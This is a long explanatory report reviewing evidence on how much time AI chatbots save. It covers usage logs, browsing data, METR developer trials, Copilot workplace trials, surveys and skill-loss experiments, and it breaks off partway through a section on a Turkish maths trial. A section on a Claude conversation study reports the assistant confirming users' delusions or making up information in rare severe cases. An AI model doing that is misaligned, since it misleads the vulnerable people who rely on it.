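| Calculation | about 3% | 27 + 56 | Compare the total cost of two mortgages |

About 3% of ChatGPT messages were calculations, or about 75 million a day, based on the daily total of over 2.5 billion messages in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million weekly users, so the average user sent about 25 messages a week. Fewer than one of these was a calculation, and about three were requests to edit or critique something. If every calculation had wasted ten seconds, the average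 user would have lost about eight seconds a week.

United Nations University reports that information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. So for a growing share of requests, users without the chatbot would probably have searched the web rather than thought for a few seconds.

Newer figures show a similar mix. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still listed practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses, although images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but leaves out company accounts and Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. Neither publication separates easy requests from hard ones.

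### Why a topic doesn't reveal difficulty

A language model classified each message under one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The researchers, who did not read the messages themselves, then combined these topics into broader categories, such as writing and seeking information.

Records of everyday use show what a request was about, but not how long the task would have taken the user alone. Correcting one misspelt word and rewriting a report can each count as one message about editing. eDiscovery Today reports that two-thirds of writing requests involve text the user already had, so this problem affects many messages.

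The topic labels are uncertain too, and a sample of over a million conversations makes the shares precise but doesn't correct wrong labels. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the researchers checked their labels on only 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People who labelled these by hand agreed only moderately about the topic, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If 3% of the 149 conversations involved calculation, that would be four or five, too few to show how accurately the model labels calculations.

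The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI reports that 49% were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task), and 11% were "expressing" (such as personal reflection or play). By 2026, according to OpenAI, people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. "Doing" doesn't quite match delegation, because a person who wants another word for "enjoy" is delegating, but a classifier could reasonably count the request as "asking".

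A share of messages also differs from a rate of delegation, which depends on how many tasks people do without the chatbot. Researchers knew that number for easy tasks in the laboratory, but a chat log contains only the requests people made. It can't show whether someone who asked for three sums last month did another three hundred in their head. OpenAI (2026) also leaves out users who give their age as under 18, who may well have more sums to do than most adults, and anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training.

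### Handing over basic decisions

Conversation records can also show how heavily some people depend on a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

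One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. The smaller model also wrongly discarded just over a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of people outsourcing personal decisions and actions were rarer, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

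Some of the people who depended most on Claude asked it about very basic decisions. According to the summary of one group of severe cases, people asked what to do before almost every action, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Their conversations ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges. Many of these people were clearly in distress, and one wrote of being unable to make a decision and just crying, so their cases are poor evidence of what happens when someone asks an AI to do arithmetic for convenience.

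The study covered single conversations, so it can't show whether people hand over increasingly basic decisions from one week to the next. Within a conversation, people who delegated decisions usually did so at a steady level, although a substantial number delegated more as they went on.

The researchers looked for a longer trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. This may reflect a change in who gives ratings. For example, as models make fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people will leave a thumbs-down for them, and troubled conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

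Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Ratings were lower than average when there were signs, often a statement of regret, that someone had acted against their own values. Such signs appeared in 0.018% of conversations in the main sample, or about 270. Some of these people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and later felt that "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up shows that someone liked the draft when they got it, but not that it saved them time or was better than what they would have written.

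On this study's scale for outsourced actions, a conversation in which Claude helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks scores "none", so someone who asked it to do all their arithmetic would not count as a case. Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

### Looking for saved time in household browsing

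Chat logs can't show how long a person would have taken alone, so even a billion conversations couldn't settle whether the chatbot saved time.

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tried to avoid this problem by looking at what else people did online. They used data from Comscore, a company whose software recorded all browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. Their main analysis compares how 42,886 of these households browsed in 2022, before almost anyone had ChatGPT, with how they browsed in 2024. A language model sorted websites into productive (such as search engines, shops and study sites), leisure (such as Facebook) and mixed (such as YouTube).

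The researchers found that adopting ChatGPT left time on productive tasks unchanged, even counting time spent on ChatGPT itself, but greatly increased leisure browsing. They conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. They did not time any tasks, so this conclusion depends on how they calculated the change in browsing and how they converted that change into an efficiency gain.

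The first must account for self-selection. For example, someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but shouldn't affect their later browsing in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a household's 2021 browsing time spent on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet.

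Households with about 2.7 times as much of this exposure (one unit on a logarithmic scale) were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew by about 2.9% more. If ChatGPT caused all of that extra growth, it must have come from the roughly two households in every hundred that adopted ChatGPT because of their exposure, so the effect on those households must have been very large:

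*effect on adopters = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5 log units*

That means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing. The same method gives almost no change in productive browsing.

Dividing by 0.019 multiplies any error by more than 50. If one percentage point of the 2.9% had some other cause, the increase would be 2.7-fold instead of 4.5-fold. For example, some students who used study sites in 2021 will have finished their courses by 2024 and had more time for games. Blank and colleagues adjusted for age, income, region and the broad types of site each household visited, and found that the more exposed households had not been changing differently from the others in the year before ChatGPT's release. These checks make other explanations less likely, but only very good checks could rule out a difference of one percentage point.

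Another problem is that a household that used ChatGPT only on a phone counts as never having used it. If exposure also led people to use ChatGPT on their phones, the true increase in adoption was more than 1.9 points, and the effect per adopter was smaller than estimated.

The estimates are also very imprecise. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing of 1.1 to about 18 times the original amount. For productive browsing, the interval runs from a fall of almost two-thirds to nearly a tripling, so "unchanged" means only that the researchers couldn't detect a change.

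A 4.5-fold increase is hard to believe in any case. Total browsing supposedly rose about 3.5-fold as well, so most of the extra leisure time must have come from something outside the data, such as television, phones or sleep, rather than from time saved on other websites. Yet by the end of 2024, ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4% of all browsing time, or very roughly 2.5% among the 16% of households that had ever tried it.

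### From browsing time to efficiency

If productive browsing didn't fall, the time saving has to be inferred from a model of how people divide their time. Blank and colleagues reason that when people spend more time online, they normally spend more time on both productive and leisure sites. They measured this using rainy weather, which keeps people indoors. When total browsing rises by 1%, productive browsing rises by about 0.93% and leisure browsing by about 1.37%, so productive browsing normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing.

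After a rise of 1.512 log units in leisure browsing, productive browsing should therefore have risen by about 1.02. It rose by only 0.011. The model assumes that the rest of the expected rise is missing because ChatGPT made productive tasks more efficient:

*e<sup>0.678 × 1.512 − 0.011</sup> − 1 ≈ 1.76, or 176%*

The lower figure of 76% assumes that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, but only by half as much. Under other assumptions in the paper, the result is as low as 1%.

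But these percentages don't measure how much more efficient the tasks became. The paper calls them "scaled" gains. In the model, people who can finish a task faster also do more such tasks, so even a large gain in efficiency reduces the total time only slightly. If *δ* is the real gain and *η* reflects how much more people do, then:

*scaled gain = (1 + δ)<sup>1 − η</sup> − 1*

Under the paper's preferred assumptions, *η* is about 0.84, so a scaled gain of 176% means that productive tasks became about 500 times as efficient, and a scaled gain of 76% means about 30 times. Every combination in the paper gives at least 23 times. The paper nevertheless describes the result as roughly a doubling of efficiency and compares it with the much smaller gains measured at work.

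No chatbot makes the average online errand 23 times as efficient. In their own example of a dramatic saving, Blank and colleagues suppose that someone with a leaking tap spends less than two minutes reading ChatGPT's answer instead of 20 to 30 minutes on forums and videos. Even this dramatic saving would make the task only about 10 to 15 times as fast. An earlier step in the calculation is probably badly wrong, most likely the 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing.

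The study is more convincing about what people were doing when they opened ChatGPT. During the half-hour periods when they used it, people spent about 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. Course platforms, job sites and writing tools were unusually common, which suggests people were using ChatGPT for coursework and job applications more than for quick sums. But this method is bad at finding the simplest requests, because someone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France may not visit any other site.

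## Time saved at work, measured and estimated

Workplace studies can give a better estimate than chat logs of how much time AI saves. Researchers can randomly assign workers to use AI or not and record how long the work takes, or they can ask workers how much time they think they save. Workers' estimates are usually higher than the measured savings. Most of this research covers tasks that take several minutes or hours, so it is only indirect evidence about simple tasks such as adding numbers or finding a synonym.

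### A slowdown that developers didn't notice

METR's trial of experienced software developers in the first half of 2025 is the best-known case of workers misjudging how AI affected their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked each of the 16 developers to list real jobs, such as fixing a bug, on a project they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it for that job. The 246 jobs took about two hours on average.

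Developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%. So the speedup illusion also occurs on tasks that take longer than a minute or two.

The developers recorded the working times themselves, but they never did the same job both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare each time with. They misjudged the difference AI made, though they were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it.

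Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to prompt the AI, review and clean up its output (9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour job) and wait for it (4%). Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Most adults know how to add 27 and 56 at least as well as these developers knew their code, so delegating the sum may slow them down too, though for a different reason. They would lose time mainly to typing, while the developers lost some time because the AI's code was unreliable, a delay that a better model could prevent.

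### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

Models got better, and METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Estimated change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
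| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

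Suppose a developer's jobs are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The average saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't say by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

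Timing tasks had become harder too. Some developers did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken.

Developers' refusal to work without AI suggests that it saves them time, but they may also refuse partly because it saves them effort. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In the first trial, some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, and many kept using the AI code editor afterwards, although AI had slowed them down. METR still believes, from talking to developers, that AI was speeding them up more by early 2026 than a year before. That seems likely, given how much the models had improved.

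### Email, documents and meetings

Office work consists of shorter tasks than software development. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs. Using it was optional. The programs recorded what workers did, so the results don't depend on workers' memories. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

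| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of receiving Copilot | Estimated effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Hours a week in online meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Hours a week in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 287.85 | −41.60 | −72.81 |
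| Hours from start to finish of a document with one author | 158.07 | +0.55 (not significant) | +1.11 (not significant) |

The clearest saving was in email. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before but spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on them. The figure of 3.6 hours for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, is less certain. It is based on the assumption that the whole saving came from workers who became regular users because they received a licence, about 36% of the group (1.3 divided by 3.6). If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high.

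Even the smaller figure depends on how the software measured time on email. It counted a worker as still on email until 15 minutes had passed without opening another message, so someone who opened one every ten minutes all morning would be recorded as on email the whole time. Workers with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, which would reduce the recorded time even if they read and wrote for just as long. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), counted time spent reading email and found a saving of only half an hour a week.

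Regular users finished shared documents about three days sooner, but they didn't necessarily spend three fewer days working on them, because the times run from creation to completion and include nights and weekends. The earlier report found that people completed documents 12% faster. That finding looks weaker in the later analysis, where the average change across all documents could easily be due to chance.

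Copilot did not change how much time workers spent in meetings, although they used it most there. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their coworkers, few of whom had Copilot, to agree to shorter meetings.

The email measurement comes closest to simple tasks of all the workplace measurements, because email is mostly small jobs. The assistant was also inside the email program, which removes some of the overhead of opening a chat window and pasting text into it. But the researchers couldn't see what any message said, so most of the saving may have come from summaries of long conversations, and none from replies such as "Tuesday is fine".

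### Twenty-six minutes a day, or not

The UK government tried the same assistant on a larger scale. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a three-month trial in late 2024, in which 20,000 civil servants received Copilot and saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Over a year, that would be about 13 working days each.

The 26-minute figure comes from users' own estimates, not from timed work. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 people chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. There was no comparison group. Enthusiasts were also more likely to answer. Only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used Copilot at all, while about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month.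 If that fifth saved nothing, the average for everyone with a licence falls to about 21 minutes, even if all the other answers are accurate.

The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in that trial, asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). These participants recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without. The analysts counted the time spent on a task as lost if the participant didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot.

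For example, if someone spends 10 minutes making a slide with Copilot and thinks it would have taken 30 minutes alone, they have saved 20 minutes. If they throw the slide away, or would never have made it without Copilot, the rule counts the 10 minutes as a loss. This can undervalue new tasks, since a slide that nobody would have made by hand may still be worth 10 minutes. But a general question about time saved per day probably misses most of the time wasted on unneeded work.

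With the correction, the department found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest on written work. Generating images and scheduling took longer with Copilot. In the wider trial, people had reported saving nine minutes on tasks such as scheduling meetings. The two methods thus produced opposite results on scheduling for the same tool in the same months, though the department's result isn't firm either, because its diaries contained only 14 scheduling tasks.

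The department found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed an improvement. Their accounts are only weak evidence that productivity didn't improve, because the evaluators interviewed just six of them and few people would notice if a colleague saved 26 minutes.

The diaries also show that people bring very small tasks to an assistant at work. Of about 1,400 recorded uses, 124 were simple questions of the kind people type into a search engine, and 89 were checks of the writer's spelling, grammar or tone. Together these made up 15% of the total. The most common use was transcribing or summarising meetings, with 234 entries.

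The Department for Work and Pensions compared staff who had Copilot with staff who didn't. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports positive effects on efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work. Again, workers reported the figures themselves, the department did not assign licences at random, and nobody measured the two groups before the trial.

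### What workers say they save

Surveys can cover far more jobs than trials can. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 about ten common kinds of work, such as analysing data and keeping records. Workers said they saved time in 37% of cases when AI helped with part of a task, and in 53% when it did most or all of the task. In both groups, about one task in six took longer than before.

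Even by workers' own accounts, AI often doesn't save time. The higher figure for tasks that AI mostly did may mean that handing over the whole job works better than sharing it, or that people hand over whole jobs only when they expect AI to do them well. Some tasks may have taken longer because they grew, for example because people did them more thoroughly.

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. They asked workers how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks, rather than asking for one overall figure. Those who had used AI for work in the past week reported working 3.8% less on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them reported almost no change, while a small group said they saved more than 20%.

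Korean workers' time savings came mostly from a few tasks, with a single task accounting for about 70% of the time a user saved, on average. The largest saving was 11.8%, for data analysis and problem-solving, while handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer with AI. Less experienced workers saved more, which fits METR's finding that AI was least useful to developers on the tasks they knew best.

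A survey sponsored by Glean, which sells AI software for searching a company's internal information, produced a much higher figure. According to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, 6,000 office and other digital workers in the US, UK and Australia said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent more than six hours a week on what the survey calls "botsitting", which includes checking the AI's output, fixing its mistakes and rerunning prompts. ITPro's *'Botsitting' is destroying productivity*, which covers the UK results, puts this at 6.4 hours and also lists supplying information that the AI lacks.

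These figures become easier to compare as hours in a 40-hour, five-day week.

| Study | How it measured the saving | Hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Software records, with Copilot given out at random | 1.3 (email only) |
| Suh and Oh | Workers' estimates for each main task | 1.5 |
| Government Digital Service | Workers' estimates for an average day | 2.2 |
| Glean's survey | Workers' estimates | 11 |

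The studies cover different people, tools and years, so method can't explain all the differences between their figures. But the two lowest figures come from the studies that recorded behaviour or asked about tasks one at a time.

Technical workers report even larger time savings. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

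METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and concluded that both had exaggerated.

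### Why estimates and measurements differ

Paul Leonardi, who helped write the Glean report, told the Miami Herald that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get the savings they claim. The time they overlook could be substantial, because botsitting took 37% of the time people in the survey spent with AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent using it to produce work. If that 37% is 6.4 hours, people spent about 17 hours a week with AI altogether.

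If workers allowed for all 17 hours when they said they saved 11, the true saving is 11 hours. If they forgot the botsitting, it falls to 4.6 hours. If they counted only the time when AI was producing work, there is no saving. It isn't clear which of these is closest. Glean also has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, because it sells software meant to give AI the company information it lacks.

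Correcting AI output may take up less of the time now, or in other jobs. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used 66% of AI output unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. But light editing can also mean nobody checked the output. In Glean's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes handed in AI-generated work they couldn't explain. The Miami Herald describes a junior engineer who pasted in thousands of lines of AI-written code before going to bed, leaving a senior colleague to find the fault. The junior engineer would probably have reported a large time saving without subtracting the colleague's time.

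Estimates also depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. The more people use AI, the less recent experience they have to base that guess on. Someone who hasn't written a report unaided for a year may remember it as slower than it was. People seem to guess better on simple tasks, since the participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment mainly misjudged the time needed with AI.

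A third difficulty is that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. If the dashboard takes one hour with AI and would have taken six without, the researcher can truthfully say that AI made the job six times as fast or saved five hours. But they wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI, so they have one hour less for everything else. This is why METR asked separately about speed and value.

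METR (2026) cites a survey of Anthropic's staff in which 27% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't have done otherwise. Simple tasks may attract even more of this extra work, because each request takes so little effort. A person who would have sent an email as it was may now ask a chatbot to check the tone, then ask for a second version.

Finally, workers may spend the saved time resting. Their estimates can still be right, but the saving won't show up in measures of output. In Suh and Oh's survey, the correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output was practically zero (0.008). The share of work time that users spent on breaks and other rest rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job.

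The evidence for "most" is thin. If people stayed at work as long as before, a 3.8% cut in active work should have increased the share of time spent resting by roughly three points, not 1.3, so some of the time remains unexplained. The near-zero correlation shows only that people who saved more time didn't report a larger change in output than people who saved less, so output may still have changed overall. Rough guesses about time saved and output would also weaken any real link between them. Still, the explanation is plausible for salaried employees with a fixed amount to do. Workers who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs, even after allowing for changes in output.

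Rest could also help explain why the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose research Dillon and colleagues cite, found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. By the end of 2023, 41% of workers in the occupations they studied had used ChatGPT at work. Someone with a fixed salary and working week could finish their work early every afternoon without any change in pay or hours. But the time savings may instead have been small. Commenting on METR's first trial, Humlum told Fortune that much real work takes more than putting a request to a chatbot.

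### The case for large savings on long tasks

AI models have kept improving since METR's trials. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Even a model that often fails can save a lot of time on a long task. Suppose, as before, that the user always notices a failure and then does the whole task by hand. Delegation saves time on average if:

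*success rate × unaided time > prompt + wait + reading + checking*

A hypothetical task takes 20 hours unaided, and a model succeeds at it half the time. Delegating the task saves time on average if describing it and checking the result take less than 10 hours in total. If the description takes one hour and the check takes three, the average saving is six hours. Even a model that never fails can save almost no time on a four-second sum, so better models matter far more for long tasks.

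Waiting also matters less on long tasks, because people can do something else in the meantime. The three seconds that a chatbot takes to answer a sum are too short for that.

The most direct evidence of large savings comes from METR's own staff. METR collected 5,305 records of work seven staff members did with Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026. Another AI model read summaries of the sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Dividing these estimates by the time each person spent gave savings factors between about 1.5 and 13. The person with the highest factor usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5.

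METR treats these factors as upper limits. In 34 examples, the AI judge usually estimated longer times than people did, and staff estimated smaller speedups than the calculated ones. In eight pieces of one person's work, about half of the estimated unaided time went to things that person wouldn't have done without AI. The method also counted a ten-minute block as working time only if the person typed something during it, so it left out longer waits. These blocks make the method unusable for simple tasks, since a ten-second question would count as ten minutes.

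People also do much of their work without AI. METR imagines a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. They complete 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so they are 2.5 times as productive. This figure assumes there are 16 hours' worth of useful coding to do. If the job needed only four hours of coding, AI would cut that to one and shorten the day from eight hours to five, a speedup of 1.6.

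AI companies have the most useful coding to do and some of the heaviest users of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic that ended in October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

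That measures how quickly models improve, and nobody timed individual tasks. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. But unlike the surveys, the estimate rests partly on test results and records of computing power, and it points the same way as developers' reports. By late 2026, AI was very probably saving skilled people a lot of time on long programming tasks, even if less than they believed.

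## What people can do once the AI is taken away

Workers who save time with AI may later have to do the same job without it, for example during an outage or to check the AI's output. To find out how well people would manage, researchers have some people practise with AI and others practise alone, then test everyone without it. People who practised with AI have often, but not always, done worse on the test, and how they used the AI seems to matter a great deal.

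### What a test without AI can show

Even when people are randomly assigned to practise with or without AI, the same gap on the final test can arise in two ways, as these invented scores illustrate.

| Invented average scores | Before practice | After practising alone | After practising with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users learn nothing | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| AI users get worse | 60% | 60% | 45% |

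The AI group finishes 15 points behind in both rows. In the top row, people who used AI can do as much as before, but they missed the benefit of practising. In the bottom row, they have lost some of their ability. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test people both before and after the practice, and some experiments skip the first test.

Most of the experiments also test people within minutes of taking the AI away. A poor score that soon could mean they learned less, or only that they were annoyed or had stopped trying.

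### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments closest to simple tasks, which involved 1,222 people online. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reports that the work has passed peer review and that the researchers presented it at a conference on language models in October 2026.

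In the first experiment, about 350 people did 12 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and getting harder. A random group had a chatbot beside the problems, with each question already provided to it. Everyone then did three more problems without a chatbot. People could skip any question, but a skipped question counted as wrong. Their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

The second experiment gave 667 people a similar set of problems, but everyone first did three problems without AI. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. One question gave two short texts about whether video gaming is a sport and asked how one author would reply to the other. People did five of these questions with or without GPT-5, then three more without it.

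| Test without AI | Solved after practising with AI | Solved after practising alone | Gap | Extra questions skipped by the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 17 points | 9 points |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 6 points | 3 points (not significant) |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 13 points | 7 points |

Each test had only three questions, so a gap of 17 points means the average person solved about half a question fewer, and a gap of 6 points means about a fifth of a question fewer.

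In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among people who had asked the chatbot for direct answers. They did worse on the test than every other group, including those who had asked for hints, and worse than they had done at the start.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more easily. One is that a chatbot that finishes a problem in seconds changes people's idea of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slower than it used to. This would make them want the chatbot more the next time. The other is that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. People in the reminder experiments similarly underestimated their own memories. Liu and colleagues didn't test either idea.

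Overlap between the practice and test problems also offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the gap in the fraction experiments. The first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice, and the second also required people to add 2/3 and 1/4. Someone who had already worked out that these make 11/12 had a head start over someone who had copied the chatbot's answer.

### Objections to the fraction experiments

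The most detailed criticism is *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* (Health Nerd, 2026), an article in the newsletter of the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz. His most serious objection is that, in the first experiment, the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, even though one group had a chatbot to solve them. This excluded 25% of the people working alone but only 3% of the people with AI.

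That could produce a large gap even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose each group had 100 people, 25 of whom were bad at fractions and would solve 20% of the test, while the other 75 would solve 75%. Removing all 25 weak people from the control group would leave an average of 75%, and removing only three from the AI group would leave about 63%, a gap of about 12 points that had nothing to do with AI. Meyerowitz-Katz calls the first experiment useless for this reason, and the 17-point figure, at least, doesn't deserve much weight.

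The second experiment addresses this objection, because neither group had AI for the three opening problems. The researchers also repeated the analysis with only the 280 or so people who got all three right. Among them, those who had practised with AI solved 78% of the test and the others solved 85%, which was still a statistically significant difference.

Skipping could explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people in the AI group would have solved all the extra questions they skipped. Meyerowitz-Katz's further claim that almost the whole loss comes from skipping therefore goes too far. On the reading test, the AI group got about 83% of the questions they attempted right, compared with about 90% for the control group. Giving up sooner is also one of the effects that Liu and colleagues set out to measure, so skipping is part of their finding even if it is a poor measure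 of ability.

It is harder to say why people skipped. They earned about $15 an hour whatever they answered, and Meyerowitz-Katz suspects that many lost interest when their help disappeared, as they might if somebody took away a calculator. The second experiment only partly addresses this. People working alone had a panel of worked examples during practice, which also disappeared before the test, so both groups lost something, but losing familiar examples is a much smaller loss than losing a chatbot that can answer everything.

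Finally, he suspects that people in the control group secretly used ChatGPT in another window throughout, while people who had just lost the official chatbot didn't bother to open another one. This worry is reasonable, because in one online pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, about 25% did so even after a clear warning.

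Cheating on that scale could explain the second experiment. If both groups could solve 71% of the test without help, and a quarter of the control group got everything right with secret help, the control group would average 78%, almost exactly what the researchers found. This assumes that nobody in the AI group cheated, which seems unlikely. Cheating could explain the reading experiment only if over half of the control group had secret help.

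The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to ask for answers or hints. People who asked for answers may be those who least wanted to do fractions, and they might have skipped more questions even without a chatbot. Comparing them with their own earlier scores accounts for differences in ability but not in patience.

The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that people do slightly worse just after losing access to a chatbot, but weak evidence about why. They don't show lasting harm. Meyerowitz-Katz quotes an earlier version of the paper, which warned of "measurable erosion" from brief use. The latest version makes the warning depend on whether the findings hold over longer periods, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

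### Practising for a maths exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that avoids several of these problems. It took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 maths classes. The exams counted towards pupils' grades, which gave them a reason to try, and staff in the room made sure nobody used other websites or programs.

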